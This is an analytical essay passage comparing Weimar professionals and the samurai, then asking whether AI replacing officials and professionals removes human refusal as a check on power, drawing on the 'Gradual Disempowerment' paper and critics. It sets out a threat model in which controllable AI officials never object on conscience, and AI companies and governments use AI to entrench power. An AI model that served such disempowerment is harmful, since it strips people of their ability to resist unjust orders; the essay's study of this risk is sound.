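Many of these professionals came to blame the republic for their troubles and moved to the nationalist right. After Hitler took power, their associations largely accepted Nazi control. In April 1933, laws removed many Jewish lawyers and teachers from their professions, which left more work for their colleagues. Professionals then lost much of the independence they had hoped a stronger state would restore.

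Jarausch's case partly supports the first claim. Educated people with strong professional associations abandoned a democracy during a crisis of income and standing. But only a minority joined the Nazi Party before 1933, and many more joined once membership helped a career, so some of what looks like resentment was opportunism or fear. Professionals in Britain and the United States also suffered in the Depression without turning to dictatorship on this scale. Unlike those countries, Germany had lost a war, and many of its professionals had never accepted the republic.

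These professionals, too, kept their function. Lawyers still argued cases and teachers still taught. But they lost income, security and career prospects, and the newly qualified lost the most.

### The samurai

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warrior class, lost their main function long before they lost their rank. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, they had little fighting to do for more than two centuries. They still received stipends, carried two swords and ranked above commoners, and they organised few revolts in that time. However, many became officials, which gave them other work that mattered, and lords short of money often cut samurai stipends.

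Rank and stipends did not guarantee the samurai's loyalty forever. The men who overthrew the shogun's government in 1868 were mostly lower-ranking samurai who still had both. Foreign pressure had exposed the government's weakness, and the best posts went to men from higher-ranking families.

The new government then took away the class's privileges. It abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's special claim to bear arms. In 1876 it banned most of them from wearing swords and replaced their stipends with government bonds. Samurai uprisings had begun in 1874. The largest, in Satsuma in 1877, drew perhaps 30,000 men or more, when Japan had around 400,000 samurai households. The government's largely conscript army defeated it within eight months.

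| Group | Function | Income | Rank | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai, about 1640–1850 | Little fighting, but much office work | Stipends, often cut | Kept | Few organised revolts |
| Samurai, 1871–1877 | Military role opened to conscripts | Stipends replaced by bonds | Mostly lost | A minority rebelled |
| German professionals, 1919–1933 | Kept | Fell or became insecure | Under threat | Many moved to the nationalist right |

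### Was it function, or income and rank?

The samurai lived for two centuries without their original function and rebelled within a few years of losing their stipends and privileges. The German professionals turned against the republic while they still had their function. Both cases suggest that losing income and rank is more politically dangerous than losing function.

Japan's samurai lost their remaining military function to conscription at about the same time as they lost their privileges, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate. Money alone does not explain the revolts, because the largest happened in Satsuma, where the government had given many samurai better terms for their stipends than it gave others. Satsuma also had a famous leader, Saigō Takamori, and a network of private schools that trained young men to fight, so the ability to organise probably mattered as much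 as the grievance.

Research on modern voters also suggests that rank matters. *Who is left behind?* distinguishes falling behind other people in income from having worse finances, and finds that falling behind drives support for the radical right. A professional whose pay stays the same while everyone else's rises could feel this loss without becoming poorer.

If function matters less than income and rank, an employer that takes away professionals' decisions but protects their pay and titles will probably make some of them miserable but not politically dangerous. The greater risk comes from people who trained for a profession and cannot enter it. They were a large part of the crisis in Germany, and the routine occupations Kurer studied also shrink through fewer new hires. Most of the young mathematicians who answered the MIT survey already expected a permanent post to be harder to get. A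 government worried about stability should therefore watch the number of entry-level posts at least as closely as the morale of established professionals.

### The power to refuse

The second claim does not depend on anyone being resentful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that this dependence may be the more important reason, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

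A government that wants to jail its critics needs police officers to arrest them, prosecutors to charge them and judges to convict them. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn somebody. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, and cannot antagonise too many of them. AI officials would remove this limit. If a government could control them, they would not build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues list these among the reasons governments will want AI officials.

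The closest real-world comparison to a state that taxed mainly the profits of AI companies may be the "rentier state", which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Because a rentier state depends less on its citizens' taxes, it has less need to listen to them. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they show only what happens when a state relies less on its citizens for taxes, not when it also relies less on them for work.

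The writer Cory Doctorow, excerpted in beSpacific's *AI is how bosses wage war on “professions”*, notes that the occupations AI enthusiasts expect chatbots to replace are ones with codes of conduct: doctors, lawyers, accountants, teachers and some engineers. Many of their professional associations can bar a member for misconduct. Doctorow accepts that a skilled professional who chooses to use AI may do well with it, but thinks employers would rather have "reverse centaurs", people who assist a machine.

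A code of conduct makes refusal easier because the professional has to answer to someone besides the employer. An accountant whose manager asks for false accounts can reply that signing them would mean losing the licence. The manager cannot easily find a replacement, since every other accountant has the same reason to refuse. Software does not have this reason, because it has no licence to lose. Doctorow also insists that chatbots cannot do these jobs. That claim is harder to maintain after 2026, but if chatbots can do the jobs, an employer can more easily replace a professional who refuses.

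An improper order is also more likely to meet a refusal when it needs more people's cooperation. If it needs 50 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If AI does most of the work and only two officials remain, the chance falls to about 10%. One refusal may not stop the order, since a superior can replace the person who refused, but it makes the order slower to carry out and harder to keep secret.

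AI systems can refuse harmful requests too, and developers train many of them to do so. But 50 copies of one system will mostly refuse or comply together, and whoever controls the system may be able to change how they all respond at once.

### Can a ceremonial professional still refuse?

Some professionals can still block decisions by withholding their approval. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every rejected insurance claim, doctors can stop the rejections by refusing to sign, even if they usually contribute little to the decision. The loan consultants at Main Finance have no such power, because the system's decision stands without their agreement. A legal requirement for professional approval may therefore have some value in a crisis, even if it seems pointless on an ordinary day.

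The ability of professionals who only sign off on decisions to refuse has limited value, because they have to notice that a decision is wrong before they can refuse it. They can more easily refuse to take part in the system at all. Doctors who sign 50 rejections in ten seconds, for example, could object to the whole arrangement but could not pick out the patient whom the insurer had treated worst.

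Reviewers also need protection, because an employer can dismiss a reviewer who objects alone, and one whose skills have faded may struggle to find another post. Laws that protect people who report wrongdoing help, as do professional associations willing to defend a member.

### Professionals often obey

A more awkward objection is that professionals with full authority have often failed to use it. Lothar Kreyssig, a German judge responsible for people under legal guardianship, realised in 1940 that the state was killing disabled patients. He protested to the justice ministry, accused a senior Nazi official of murder and ordered hospitals not to transfer his wards. The ministry forced him into retirement but did not imprison him. No other German judge is known to have done the same, and doctors helped select the patients for killing.

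Cigna's medical directors signed even though they faced nothing like a dictatorship. The hypothetical model in which each official independently has a 5% chance of refusing is therefore too optimistic. People watch what their colleagues do, and a government that has already removed the people most likely to object can expect the rest to go along.

Professionals' ability to refuse orders is a weaker check than its defenders imply, and losing it would matter less than they fear. But counting open refusals probably understates its value, because managers and ministers also avoid giving orders they expect people to reject, and those cannot be counted. Kreyssig could act only because, as a judge, he had legal authority over the patients' affairs. A clerk who passed on a computer's decision would have had less chance to notice the deaths and no power to forbid a transfer.

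### When refusal protects the profession

Professions also protect themselves by refusing to cooperate. In the 1930s the American Medical Association opposed Group Health, a non-profit plan in Washington that paid its doctors a salary. The association and its local society threatened to expel doctors who worked for the plan and made it hard for them to use hospitals. Both organisations presented this as a matter of professional ethics, but in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld their conviction for restraining trade. In 1962 most doctors in Saskatchewan stopped normal work for about three weeks to oppose public medical insurance. The province introduced it anyway, and the rest of Canada later copied it.

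Neither case would surprise sociologists of the professions, since a monopoly over certain work gives its holders something to defend. A profession may fight an AI system that would help its clients and claim to be protecting the public. Individual refusals can also do harm. American judges who reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant are using the same independence that would let them resist an unjust government.

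This is a good reason not to preserve every professional's veto. If software detects cancer better than a doctor, keeping the doctor's power to overrule it as a safeguard against some future tyranny would cause avoidable deaths now. The argument for letting professionals refuse is strongest where an institution uses force or takes away someone's liberty or livelihood, and weakest where the client can go elsewhere. Lawmakers could also protect a professional who refuses a particular order and gives reasons an outside body can examine, without protecting a boycott meant to keep out competitors.

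### Would people resist in time?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as each change reinforces the next. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is coming, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause serious conflict before such AI exists, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

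Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give too little weight to opposition. Mathematicians, for example, began to organise against AI companies within months of the first major AI proofs. But such opposition may not succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments to use AI to detect unrest before it spreads.

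The success of resistance by professionals may depend on its timing. The samurai of Satsuma rebelled after the government had built an army that could fight without them, and that army defeated them. Professionals who strike or refuse to sign while their employers still need them have a much better chance of winning legal protection for refusal than those who wait until AI systems can run without them.
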